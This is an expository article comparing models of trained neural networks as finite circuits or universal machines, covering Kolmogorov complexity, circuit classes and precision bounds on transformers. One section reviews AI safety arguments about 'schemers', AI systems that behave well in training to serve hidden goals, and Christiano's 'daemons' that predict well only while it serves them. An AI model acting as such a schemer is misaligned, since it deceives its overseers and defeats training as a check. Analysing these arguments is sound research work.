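# Trained neural networks as bounded circuits or as universal machines

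## Programs, circuits and the question about trained networks

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Very many settings of the weights fit the same examples but give different outputs on other inputs, so predicting how a trained network will behave on new inputs requires a theory of which settings training tends to reach. Researchers have not settled on such a theory. Instead, they have used two mathematical models of computation from computer science as stand-ins for the network, each with its own notion of a simple function.

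A trained network can be modeled as a program that runs on a universal computer and can loop for any number of steps, or as a circuit, a fixed arrangement of gates through which the input passes once. The choice of model affects which functions count as simple. A function that takes three lines of code and a trillion steps is simple as a program but may be enormous as a circuit. Some arguments in AI safety about which goals training will produce rely on the program model, and critics reply that a real network is very different from such a program.

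### Programs and the universal prior

The standard model of a program is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol from a finite alphabet, and a head that sits over one cell and is in one of finitely many states. At each step the machine reads the symbol under the head. A finite table, the transition function, maps that symbol and the current state to a symbol to write, a new state, and an instruction to move left, move right, stay or halt. Because the tape has no end, one machine handles inputs of every length. The machine is not guaranteed to stop. As the textbook chapter *Loops and infinity* points out, it is very easy to write a table with no halt instruction.

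A universal Turing machine takes the description of any other machine as part of its input and reproduces that machine's behavior. The slowdown is small. According to a theorem in *Lecture 2*, from a University of Washington course, if the original machine takes T steps, the universal machine can produce the same output in on the order of T log T steps. From here on, "program" means the string of bits that a universal machine reads as the description of another machine.

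The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. For a function f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. Both lengths depend on the universal machine, much as the length of a piece of software depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits that dependence. Let U and V be two universal machines, and let someone write, once, an interpreter for V in the language of U, c bits long. Any V-program with this interpreter in front of it is a U-program for the same object, so

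K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every x,

where c does not depend on x. The same argument runs in the other direction with another constant. For large objects the constant hardly matters. For small ones it can swamp everything, since a sufficiently odd machine might print any chosen string in response to a single bit.

K's second drawback is that no algorithm can compute it. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing which shorter programs halt, and no general method can determine this. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) use a computable substitute, the length of the shortest program that halts within set limits on steps and tape. As the limits rise, this length falls toward K, up to an additive constant.

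The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, turns program length into probability. A prior is a weighting of hypotheses before any data arrive, and Solomonoff's prior gives a program of k bits a weight of 2^(−k). The number comes from counting. Fill the program tape with N random bits, where N is large; there are 2^N ways to do it. A program of k bits takes up the first k cells, and the machine never reads the other N − k, which can therefore hold anything. So 2^(N−k) of the possible tapes run that program, and its share is

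2^(N−k) / 2^N = 2^(−k).

With N = 100, a 10-bit program accounts for 2^90 tapes and a 20-bit program for 2^80, about a thousand times fewer. (To keep the shares from adding up to more than one, we can design the machine so that no program is the beginning of another.) The weight of a function is the sum of the shares of all programs that compute it, and short programs contribute most of it.

The formula does not include running time, so a 50-bit program that halts after 2^100 steps gets the same weight as one that halts after ten. Restricting the prior to programs that finish within set time and memory limits gives a resource-bounded universal prior.

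### Circuits

Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, define a Boolean circuit as a directed graph without cycles, in which bits enter at input nodes, pass through gates that compute AND, OR or NOT, and leave at output nodes. Such a circuit has no tape and no loop. Its size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. (Arora and Barak also count the input nodes, and other texts leave out the NOT gates, but these differences don't affect anything below.) Size measures total work, and depth measures time if every gate fires as soon as its inputs are ready.

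A threshold gate is a more powerful component. It takes any number of input bits, multiplies each by a fixed weight, and outputs 1 when the sum reaches a fixed threshold. If every weight is 1 and the threshold is half the number of inputs, the gate takes a majority vote. A threshold gate does roughly what one artificial neuron does, and theorists have long used shallow circuits of these gates to model neural networks.

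A circuit with n input wires takes exactly n bits. To compare circuits with a program that handles every length, theorists use a circuit family, which is a sequence of circuits, one for each input length. The circuits in a family need not resemble one another, so a family can solve problems that no program can. Suppose the Turing machines are numbered, and the problem is to decide whether machine number n outputs 1 when its input is a row of n ones. No program answers this correctly for every n, but a circuit family does, as Arora and Barak show, because the answer for each n is a single bit that can be built into the circuit for that length. The family exists, though nobody has a method for finding it.

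Requiring uniformity rules out such families. A family is uniform when one short, fast program, given n, prints the circuit for inputs of length n. A family has polynomial size when the number of gates in each circuit stays below some fixed power of n. Arora and Barak prove that uniform families of polynomial size solve exactly the problems that Turing machines solve in polynomial time.

The proof unrolls a program that runs for T steps into a circuit, with a separate block of gates for each step, including every repeated step of a loop. After some rearranging of the head's movements, each step depends on only a constant number of earlier ones, so each block can be small, and the blocks together contain roughly T log T gates. Under this construction, a longer running time means a larger circuit, whereas the universal prior does not penalize running time. The gate count is an upper bound,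 since a smaller circuit for the same function may exist.

Every function of n bits has a circuit, so circuits are not the weaker model in every respect. *Boolean Circuits*, a set of University of Waterloo course notes, describes a construction with one AND gate for each row of the truth table where the answer is 1 and an OR gate to combine them. This takes about 2^n gates in the worst case, and most functions need nearly that many. Arora and Barak count at most s^(3s) circuits of size s, far too few to cover the 2^(2^n) functions of n bits unless s is close to 2^n. For 100 input bits, almost every function needs more than 10^27 gates. A network of any realistic size therefore computes one of a tiny minority of functions, however it is trained.

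### Parity in both models

The parity of n bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. A short loop can compute it by starting with the answer 0, reading the bits one at a time, flipping the answer at every 1, and printing it after the last bit. A Turing machine needs little more than two states, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". The same program works for every n, so K(parity) is a small constant.

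A circuit computes the parity of n bits with n − 1 XOR gates. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, so it replaces two bits with one bit of the same parity, and n − 1 gates reduce the input to a single bit. For 1,024 bits, the circuit has 1,023 gates, with depth 1,023 if they form a chain and depth 10 if they form a balanced tree. Each XOR gate can be built from two AND gates, one OR gate and one NOT gate, since x XOR y equals (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y).

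The circuit repeats in hardware an operation that the loop contains only once, so listing the circuit's gates one by one takes many bits. The circuit has 2,047 nodes, so naming one takes 11 bits, and each XOR gate has two sources to name. A plain wiring list therefore takes 22 × 1,023 = 22,506 bits. A program that prints the same list is short, because the family is uniform. "The length of the circuit" can therefore refer to very different numbers, depending on whether the description may exploit the repetition.

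Threshold gates make the path much shorter, because two layers are enough for any number of inputs n. The first layer has n gates side by side. The first gate fires when at least one input is 1, the second when at least two are, and so on, so if m inputs are 1, the first m gates fire. The second layer is a single threshold gate that adds their outputs with alternating signs, +1, −1, +1, and so on. The total is 1 when m is odd and 0 when m is even.

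### The order of the circuit classes

Complexity theorists sort problems by the circuits that solve them. The table lists the five classes relevant here, each containing the one above it. The first three rows assume uniform circuit families; without that condition, even AC0 would contain undecidable problems.

| Class | What solves the problems in it | An example | Strictly smaller than the next class? |
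|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth, polynomial size, AND and OR gates with any number of inputs | Adding two n-bit numbers | Yes, proved |
| TC0 | The same, with threshold gates as well | Multiplying two n-bit numbers | Conjectured |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n, gates with at most two inputs | Finding the value of a Boolean formula that is part of the input | Conjectured |
| P | Uniform circuits of polynomial size and any depth | Finding the value of a circuit that is part of the input | Yes, proved |
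| P/poly | Polynomial size and any depth, uniform or not | The undecidable question about machine number n | |

P/poly is also the set of problems that a fast program can solve with the help of an advice string that depends only on the length of the input. The circuit's wiring list can serve as the advice.

At the top of the table, parity separates AC0 from TC0. In the early 1980s Miklós Ajtai, and independently Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, showed that no circuit family of constant depth and polynomial size computes parity with only AND, OR and NOT gates, and the two-layer construction above shows that parity is in TC0. At the bottom, the undecidable question separates P from P/poly.

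TC0 is conjectured to be smaller than P, but no one has proved it. Arora and Barak wrote in 2007 that theorists could not even separate NC1 from the polynomial hierarchy, a class that contains P and many problems that seem much harder. It is even unknown whether non-uniform TC0 circuits, which are built from threshold gates, can solve every problem in nondeterministic exponential time. Theorists have proved that transformers, the networks behind current language models, are in TC0 under certain assumptions about depth and precision. To conclude from this that such a transformer cannot evaluate long formulas, one has to assume that TC0 and NC1 differ, as nearly everyone in the field does.

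### How program counting entered arguments about training

The alignment debate over these models is about what sort of algorithm training selects. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, wrote a report on "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training because good behavior serves some other goal they hold. His counting argument is that many goals would lead a schemer to earn high reward, whereas a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal, so other things equal, training should produce a schemer. A companion argument appeals to simplicity, since a schemer can have almost any goal, including a very simple one. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both arguments. They suggest that the literature on scheming was inspired by speculation about Solomonoff induction (prediction with the universal prior), and they object that neural networks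 look nothing like it. Their suggestion about the literature's origins is tentative, and the passages they quote from Carlsmith count goals and do not mention program length. Still, counting arguments and simplicity arguments are closely related. A reply under their essay explains why, using the same reasoning as the tape count. A short specification leaves more bits free, so more bit strings satisfy it.

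They had in mind a speculation by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. In *Open question* (2018), he imagined searching for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and then relying on it in future. The search might turn up what he called a daemon, a goal-directed reasoner that predicts well only as long as doing so serves its goals. He was "pretty convinced" that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, and traced the problem to "too much compute". Solomonoff induction penalizes programs only for their length, so a short program can run long enough to contain an elaborate reasoner without further penalty.

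Christiano then asked what would happen if we selected the smallest circuit instead. Reasoning requires gates in a circuit, so one that works out whether it should predict well, concludes that it should, and then predicts seems larger than one that predicts directly. He offered this as an intuition and left the proof open. He also did not think that circuit size describes real training, because nearly all realistic learning procedures strongly favor simplicity, for example by using the same weights in many places.

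Counting circuits instead of programs matters for more than daemons. Suppose a circuit-length prior gives a function less weight the more bits it takes to write down its smallest circuit. This penalizes both long computations and repetition. With the plain wiring list above, parity on 1,024 bits would get a weight of around 2^(−22,506), whereas the universal prior gives it 2 to the minus some small constant. An argument that a certain kind of algorithm is common among short programs therefore doesn't apply to small circuits without further argument.

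The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to show that "random" has no meaning until someone says how the drawing works. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if it crosses a random radius at right angles at a random point, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point in the circle. In the discussion below the post, one participant first counted goals as bit strings weighted by length, and later proposed counting the possible weight settings of a gigantic transformer. The poster found the transformer a more reasonable place to start and guessed that it would give a less pessimistic answer. Neither of them calculated an answer by either method, and it is hard to see how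 they could have.

### One network and a family of networks

People who ask whether a network "is" a program or a circuit tend to conflate two questions, one about a particular network and one about what happens as inputs grow.

A forward pass is a single run of a network from input to one output. If a network with fixed weights reads 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, it has about 10^4699 possible inputs. That number is finite, and every function on a finite set of inputs can be computed by a circuit and by a program, if only one that looks up the answer in a stored list, so nothing here is uncomputable. The classes in the table don't apply either, because they sort problems by how the required resources grow with n, and here n is fixed. Membership in TC0, for example, isn't defined for a single circuit such as the parity circuit for 1,024 bits. The sensible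 questions about a fixed network are how large a circuit it amounts to and which functions fit into a circuit of that size.

Claims about what transformers can do in general concern families of networks, and whether they hold depends on what is allowed to grow. Inputs may get longer while the number of layers stays fixed. Precision, the number of bits that store a weight or an intermediate value, may grow with the input or have no limit. Shaw and colleagues write that a transformer with finitely many layers and a finite context window cannot be strictly universal, but they construct a family of transformers that comes arbitrarily close. For any limit on steps and tape, the family contains a transformer that simulates a universal Turing machine within that limit, with layers in proportion to the steps and a context window in proportion to the tape. Transformers can therefore be described both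 as circuits and as universal, because each one is a finite circuit while the family as a whole approaches universality.

Being finite also doesn't settle whether a network is better treated as a circuit or as a universal machine. Arora and Barak note that a circuit of about C × T gates can compute anything that a chip of size C computes in time T. By that standard every laptop is a finite circuit, but programmers still do well to treat laptops as universal machines, because a laptop reuses the same hardware for billions of steps and a short program can therefore set off a very long computation. A single forward pass has a fixed number of layers and cannot run longer on a harder input. A language model can run longer on a harder input if it writes text and then reads it back, and much of the disagreement depends on whether "the network" means the single pass or the whole process.

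There are three competing views on whether trained networks are bounded circuits or universal machines. On the bounded-circuit view, a trained network is one finite circuit of fixed depth, so arguments about programs drawn at random from a universal machine do not describe it. On the Turing-completeness view, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if it has unlimited precision, can generate intermediate text, or can use external memory. On the resource-bounded view, which came up in an exchange between Belrose and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, a network is bounded, but training may still favor hypotheses much as a universal prior would.

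## The case that a trained network is one finite circuit

On the bounded-circuit view, a trained network is one finite circuit because all its parts are finite. It has finitely many weights, each stored in finitely many bits. Its input is a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, and its context window limits the length of that sequence. One forward pass therefore maps a finite set of inputs to a finite set of outputs, and a fixed number of gates can compute that function. *Rethinking Arithmetic for Deep Neural Networks* (Constantinides, 2019) treats this as the only case that arises in practice, since real computers have finite precision.

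A forward pass also contains no instruction of the form "repeat until done", so it always halts. Shorter inputs take less time, but a hard question takes no longer than an easy one of the same length.

One can write out the entire function that a very small network computes. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on a string of 40 binary digits, in which the parity of each three consecutive digits determined the next. With two possible tokens and a window of three, the model has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible inputs. They ran it on all 14 and recorded the outputs in a table, which describes its behavior completely. Such a table exists for every language model, though they estimated that the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, would have about 10^9632 non-zero entries.

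### Counting networks and functions

Take an illustrative model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 8,192 tokens. Its weights occupy

7 × 10^9 × 16 = 1.12 × 10^11 bits,

so there are at most 2^(1.12 × 10^11) distinct networks with this architecture (the arrangement of layers that the weights fill in). They compute fewer functions than that, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the output.

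One token carries log2(50,000) ≈ 15.6 bits, so a full window carries about 128,000 bits, and there are about 2^128,000, or 10^38,500, full-length inputs. A yes-or-no function gives one of two answers to each input, so there are 2^(10^38,500) such functions. There are only 2^(1.12 × 10^11) networks, so they can compute almost none of these functions.

The same numbers limit how many answers training could set independently. Producing every possible pattern of yes and no on m chosen inputs requires at least 2^m different networks, so m cannot exceed 1.12 × 10^11. The architecture and the answers already chosen would fix the answers on the rest of the 10^38,500 inputs.

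Most of those inputs are gibberish, so counting them all exaggerates the comparison. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of meaningful contexts at about T × b^(K−1), where T is the vocabulary size, K is the window and b is the number of tokens that can sensibly follow a given token. Even if b is only 10, the illustrative model has about 10^8,196 meaningful contexts, which is still far more than its number of bits.

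The count is not evidence for circuits over programs, however. The weights, preceded by a short interpreter, are a program for the network's function f, so K(f) ≤ 1.12 × 10^11 + c, where c is the length of the interpreter. Programs up to that length are about as few, compared with all functions, as networks are. The two differ in running time, because a program of fifty bits or a hundred billion may run for any number of steps, whereas every network with this architecture runs for the same number.

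The bounded-circuit view's main point about training is that a preference for short or fast algorithms cannot directly rank the networks training can reach, because they all have the same number of bits, the same layers and the same running time. If training favors some functions, the bias must come from something else, such as how many weight settings compute each function or which settings the training procedure reaches first.

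### How many bits a weight has

Sixteen bits per weight is now at the high end. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* (2026) lists three formats the company trains with: BF16 with 16 bits per value, MXFP8 with 8.25 and NVFP4 with 4.5. The fractions come from scale factors shared by neighboring values. In NVFP4, a block of 16 four-bit values shares one eight-bit scale, so each value takes (4 × 16 + 8) / 16 = 4.5 bits. The lab used NVFP4 for the forward pass in most of the large layers of its model Inkling 2 Small throughout training.

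Models often store their weights in a mix of number formats. NVIDIA compressed Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion weights, by keeping the attention weights at 16 bits, moving some other layers to 8, and storing most of the "experts" at 4. (Experts are parallel blocks of weights, and each token uses only a few of them.) The model shrank from 1,121 to 352.3 gigabytes, or about 5 bits per weight, and in the company's tests a version of roughly that size kept a median of 98.5% of the original's scores. A four-bit value has a sign and one of only eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6).

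At 4.5 bits per weight, the illustrative model would have 3.15 × 10^10 bits. If compression harmed it as little as it harmed Nemotron, more than two thirds of its original bits contributed very little. So 1.12 × 10^11 bits is an upper bound on the information in the network's description, and probably a loose one.

### From arithmetic to gates

Constantinides describes the standard route from a network to a circuit. An engineer first replaces real numbers with finite-precision ones, and a design tool then replaces each arithmetic operation with a small circuit of gates. Only the first step changes the outputs. A network running on a computer already uses finite-precision numbers, so the circuit can match it bit for bit, provided it adds numbers in the same order, because rounding makes the order matter. In his example, each neuron computes a weighted sum of two inputs in 4-bit arithmetic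 and replaces negative results with 0. In the resulting circuit, every node is a gate with one or two inputs.

Multiplying two numbers of two bits each shows what such a circuit looks like. Write the factors as a1a0 and b1b0, and the product as p3p2p1p0. Then

p0 = a0 AND b0
p1 = (a1 AND b0) XOR (a0 AND b1)
c = (a1 AND b0) AND (a0 AND b1)
p2 = (a1 AND b1) XOR c
p3 = (a1 AND b1) AND c

where c is the carry. For 3 × 3, all four input bits are 1, and the circuit returns 1001, which is 9. This takes six AND gates and two XOR gates, the same breakdown as in *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (2022). An exhaustive search in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) found that no circuit of two-input gates does it with fewer than eight.

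Addition works column by column, as on paper. Each column takes two digits and a carry, and five gates produce the sum digit and the next carry, so 80 gates suffice to add two 16-bit whole numbers. Multiplying longer numbers takes one AND gate for each pair of digits, one from each number, plus adders to combine the results. With the extra circuitry for floating-point numbers, a multiplication and an addition together take on the order of 1,000 gates at 16 bits.

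The remaining part is the nonlinearity, a function that the network applies to each neuron's sum. The simplest common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0. For a 16-bit number, this takes one NOT gate on the sign bit and 15 AND gates that let the other bits through only if the sign is positive. Smoother nonlinearities can use a lookup table. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) extends an earlier result to show that a circuit of depth 3 with at most 2^k + k + m gates can compute any function from k bits to m bits. For 16 bits in and 16 bits out, that is 65,568 gates. Chip designers use far fewer, but the bound shows that a finite circuit can compute any nonlinearity with 16-bit inputs and outputs.

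Merrill and Sabharwal then assemble a whole transformer in this way. Within a layer, attention takes three steps. One set of circuits scores how relevant each position in the text is to every other, a summing circuit normalizes the scores, and another adds up the information from all positions, weighted by the normalized scores. A last circuit performs the rest of the layer, combining the result with what the position already held. Stacking these layers gives the full circuit, whose depth is proportional to the number of layers. They built it for a theorem about growing inputs, which the next section covers, but the construction also works at a fixed length.

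Fixing the weights makes the circuit smaller, because multiplying by a known constant is easier than multiplying two unknown numbers. In *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that multiplying by a fixed 4-bit weight takes 42.5 transistors on average, about a sixth as many as a general 4-bit multiplier. They designed a chip set for gpt-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI whose neurons have 2,880 inputs each. Since a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, they route all of a neuron's inputs with the same weight to one region, add them, and multiply the sum by that weight once. Each neuron then needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880, and its weights are encoded only in how the wires are routed.

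Their design exists only on paper, but a startup, Taalas, has built such a chip for a smaller model, as Willison noted in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (2026). In the company's announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic says that the weights have 3 or 6 bits and admits to some loss of quality. The chip is not completely hardwired, since users can change the size of the context window and add small sets of trainable weights. It still shows that a trained language model can be a circuit, and anyone can now send it queries.

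### One set of weights, many copies of the circuit

A chip of this kind contains each weight once and processes the tokens in turn, keeping intermediate results in memory. A Boolean circuit cannot reuse its gates, so it needs a separate copy of the hardware for every position in the window. The copies are identical because a transformer applies the same weights at each position.

For the illustrative model with a full window, the weights require 7 × 10^9 × 8,192 ≈ 6 × 10^13 multiplications, and comparing positions in attention adds somewhat more. At 1,000 gates per multiplication, the circuit has about 6 × 10^16 gates. Identifying one gate takes 56 bits, so a plain wiring list with two sources per gate would take nearly 7 × 10^18 bits, about sixty million times the length of the weights. As with parity, the circuit has a short description because it is repetitive.

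The network uses the same weights at every position in the text, but each layer has its own weights. An operation that the network performs in layer 5 is therefore not available in layer 20 unless training has put it there as well. Suppose a model has to follow a chain of references, from a person to her manager to the manager's manager, and each link takes one layer. The same lookup must then occur in several layers, each with its own weights for it, whereas a program could contain the lookup once and run it in a loop. Looking up the managers of a thousand different people at a thousand positions requires no more weights than looking up one.

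For mixture-of-experts models, the number of gates overstates the computation actually done. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, but only 49 billion are active for any one token, and its context window holds a million tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Software skips the inactive experts, whereas a circuit evaluates every gate. A direct translation into a circuit would therefore use all 1.6 trillion weights at every position and discard most of the results, doing over thirty times as much work as the software.

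### Weights as an advice string

A trained transformer consists of a short, general program and a very long list of weights that no short program is known to produce without the training data. Complexity theory describes this combination with the class P/poly, in which a polynomial-time program receives an advice string along with its input. For a transformer, the program is the code that runs it, the advice is the weights, and the input is the text.

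Fortnow (2026) develops this reading in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*. A language model assigns a probability to every text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Fortnow models the result of training as a P/poly-computable distribution, meaning that a family of polynomial-size circuits can compute the probability of the next bit from the bits so far. A single forward pass easily fits within that limit. But at about a hundred layers, it is too shallow to support his broader claim that neural networks are roughly equivalent to P/poly, so he adds written reasoning and code execution to support that claim.

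Fortnow notes that the largest models have about a trillion weights and a window of about a million tokens, and he treats the weights as comparable to advice of polynomial length. The illustrative model has 1.12 × 10^11 bits of advice, which is between the square and the cube of its 128,000 input bits. This arithmetic proves little for a network with a fixed window, and Fortnow warns that the terms must be used carefully at a fixed length.

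His other reasons for the comparison are better. Training takes months and a pass takes seconds, so the weights contain the results of a computation that nobody could repeat for each query. They also act as a lossy compression of the training data. And new weights can change how the same architecture computes, though he admits this is harder to express mathematically. He also points out a limit to the analogy, which is that the learning process is typically uniform. A short training program extracts the weights from a large amount of data, so they are not arbitrary advice of the kind that lets P/poly contain undecidable problems.

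Fortnow's main theorem shows that a polynomial-size circuit can miss a pattern that a short program can produce. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator expands a short random key into a long string that no polynomial-size circuit can distinguish from coin flips. The generator and its key form a short program for the string, so the universal prior gives it far more weight than a typical random string of that length. Fortnow proves that if a P/poly-computable model predicts these strings at least as well as coin-flipping does, and gives no string a probability too close to zero, then the model must itself be almost indistinguishable from coin-flipping. The theorem assumes that such generators exist, as most cryptographers believe, and it concerns long strings in the limit, so it illustrates the gap between programs and circuits but doesn't measure it for any actual model.

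### The laptop objection

A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory holds about 1.3 × 10^11 bits, slightly more than the weights of the illustrative model occupy, yet programmers rightly treat it as a universal machine. If a finite laptop can be a general-purpose computer, it is hard to see why being finite should stop a neural network from being one.

The best reply is that the argument rests on how running time relates to program length, not on finiteness. On a laptop, changing a loop so that it runs a billion times instead of a million takes about ten more bits of program. In a forward pass, the number of layers fixes the number of successive steps. If the illustrative model has 32 layers, each holds about 220 million weights, so adding one more layer takes about 3.5 billion bits.

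The reply also compares the right things. *Exstill* (2026), a chip proposal, notes that a graphics processor can run any model because it receives both the architecture and the weights at run time. The processor is therefore the laptop's counterpart, and a trained network corresponds to one program running on it, without open-ended loops. Hardware designers can measure the difference. In the superconducting design of *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026), a chip that accepts any weights for its architecture needs 6.8 to 11 times as much logic as one with a single model wired in.

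But the reply shows only that the number of successive steps is limited. It shows much less about the total amount of work, which is about 10^16 gates in a single pass. A network also does not need new weights for every repetition, since it uses each weight at thousands of positions at once. An elaborate computation that splits into parallel parts could therefore fit into a pass, and the reply does not rule out a goal-directed algorithm that is broad and shallow.

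A fixed circuit can also be general in the sense that its input selects what it does. Liu and colleagues argue that a model can be wired permanently into silicon because one language model can translate, write code and answer questions, so the hardware no longer has to be flexible. Merrill and Sabharwal show this kind of generality mathematically by constructing a transformer that reads the description of a circuit along with an input and returns that circuit's output. The prompt then acts as a program, as on a universal machine, except that the circuit it describes has to be shallow.

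The laptop objection defeats any argument that a network is unlike a program simply because it is finite, but it does not defeat the narrower claim that a forward pass cannot carry out a long chain of steps from a short description. Christiano's worry about daemons depended on the universal prior allowing short programs to run for many steps. The narrower claim applies only to a single pass, not to a model that reads back its own text.

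## What fixed depth rules out as inputs grow

A transformer with 32 layers performs the same number of sequential steps on ten tokens as on ten thousand. For many problems this is enough, because the extra work can be done in parallel. For others, every known method needs more sequential steps as the input gets longer, so none of them fits in a fixed number of layers at all lengths. Complexity theory can classify problems this way, but only when its claims are about inputs that grow without limit.

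The central theorem comes from *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, the 2022 paper in which Merrill and Sabharwal built the transformer circuit described above. It applies to transformers with a fixed number of layers in which every value has at most c × log₂ n bits, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant. For each such transformer, a uniform family of threshold circuits computes the same function, with polynomial size and a depth that does not depend on n. Fixed-depth transformers with logarithmic precision can therefore solve only problems in uniform TC0.

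Logarithmic precision gives each value roughly as many bits as it takes to index a position in the text. With 1,024 tokens, an index takes 10 bits, so a constant factor of c = 2 gives each value 20 bits. One value can then identify two positions but cannot hold the whole text, so the network has to spread the text over many positions and process them in parallel.

### Why a fixed number of layers gives fixed depth

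The proof handles operations on a few values differently from sums over the whole text.

Scoring how relevant one position is to another involves only two values, so the input has on the order of log n bits. The depth-3 lookup circuit described earlier needs about 2^k gates for k input bits, so when k = c log n it needs about n^c, which is polynomial in n. For a function of one 20-bit value at n = 1,024, that is about a million gates. The circuit is wasteful, but it works for any function, so the theorem holds whatever attention score, nonlinearity or normalization the network uses. The method does need low precision, because it would take 2^n gates if each value had n bits.

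Attention also has to add n numbers, one from each position. Together they have n × c log n bits, far too many for the same method. No other circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can add them with AND, OR and NOT gates alone, because the last binary digit of the sum of n bits is their parity, which these circuits cannot compute. Threshold gates make the addition possible because a row of them can count how many inputs are 1, as in the two-layer parity circuit. For floating-point numbers, the circuit first shifts every number onto a common scale, making each a whole number with polynomially many bits. A standard threshold circuit of constant depth then adds these whole numbers, and a last step rounds the total back to c log n bits.

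Write D for the depth of this summing circuit. Each layer of the transformer needs two such sums, one for the scores and one for the weighted values, and three rounds of lookup circuits of depth 3, which makes 9 + 2D. Turning the tokens into numbers at the start takes another 3, so the whole circuit has depth

3 + (9 + 2D) × d.

For 32 layers, the depth is 291 + 64D regardless of the length of the text. Longer texts only make the circuit wider, since it scores about n² pairs of positions.

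The proof must also show that the circuit family is uniform. Merrill and Sabharwal describe a program that prints the circuit for any n using O(log n) bits of memory. It tracks its current layer, position and gate, and computes each row of a lookup table just before printing it. Without this step, the theorem would only place transformers in a class that contains undecidable problems, and we would learn little about what they can't do.

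The theorem covers a single forward pass, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that it does not apply to a model that conditions on its own earlier output. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that the bound still holds when a network's width grows as a power of n, or when it receives polynomially many blank padding tokens as extra workspace.

### Fewer bits and more bits

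Real networks store values in a constant number of bits however long the text is, which further limits what they can compute. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) report in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that transformers with constant precision recognize only problems in AC0. It follows that no such transformer computes parity at every length. To average over n positions, a network has to give each one a weight of 1/n, and with a fixed number of bits 1/n eventually rounds to 0. Counting fails too, because a running total that goes up by 1 eventually stops increasing. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, which has 11 significant binary digits, the total stops at 2,048 because 2,049 rounds back down. A 32-bit total stops at about 16.8 million.

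The AC0 result depends on when the network rounds. If a network could add n values of +1 and −1 exactly and round only the total, the sign would give the majority vote, which AC0 circuits cannot compute. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) rounds once, after an exact sum, and notes that other theorists have argued for rounding after every addition.

The circuits need threshold gates because attention averages over positions. With unique hard attention, each position attends to exactly one other position, so the network never sums over the text. Kolaitis and Sengupta place these transformers in AC0 even when they use arbitrarily precise rational numbers.

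Chiang's main results concern much higher precision. He proves that transformers stay in uniform TC0 when each value has polynomially many bits, such as n². The survey cites his paper for logarithmic precision, but his theorem allows far more bits. He uses constant-depth threshold circuits for arithmetic, which can multiply n long numbers together or divide one by another, because a lookup table for an n²-bit value would need 2^(n²) rows. The attention formula also needs exponentials, which he computes from a power series truncated after a number of terms proportional to the number of bits.

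Addition is again the difficult step, because numbers with such long exponents can differ so much in size that putting them on a common scale would take exponentially many bits. Chiang sorts the numbers into blocks of similar size and adds each block exactly. The largest block sum alone determines the rounded answer, unless it lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers. In that case, the sign of the next largest block sum determines which way to round.

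| Bits per value | Example at n = 1,024 | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 16 | Only problems in AC0, given suitable rounding |
| Proportional to log n | 20 | Only problems in TC0 |
| A fixed power of n | 1,048,576 | Only problems in TC0 |

Chiang also drops rounding for one simplified type of transformer, which averages equally over the highest-scoring positions, has rational weights and does not use layer normalization. Its values never need more than polynomially many bits, so it stays within TC0 even with exact arithmetic. For ordinary attention with exact real numbers, the problem is still in TC0 if the network's outputs for "yes" and "no" differ by at least 2 to the minus some power of n. A fixed-depth transformer can therefore solve problems outside TC0 only by basing its answer on smaller differences.

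So even a great deal of extra precision does not make a fixed-depth transformer universal. This conclusion does not depend on any unproven conjecture, because a program with memory proportional to log n can solve every problem in uniform TC0, and the space hierarchy theorem shows that some solvable problems need more memory. Proofs that transformers are Turing complete therefore have to remove the limit on precision or on the number of steps, for instance by letting the model generate text and read it back.

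### Permutations of five objects

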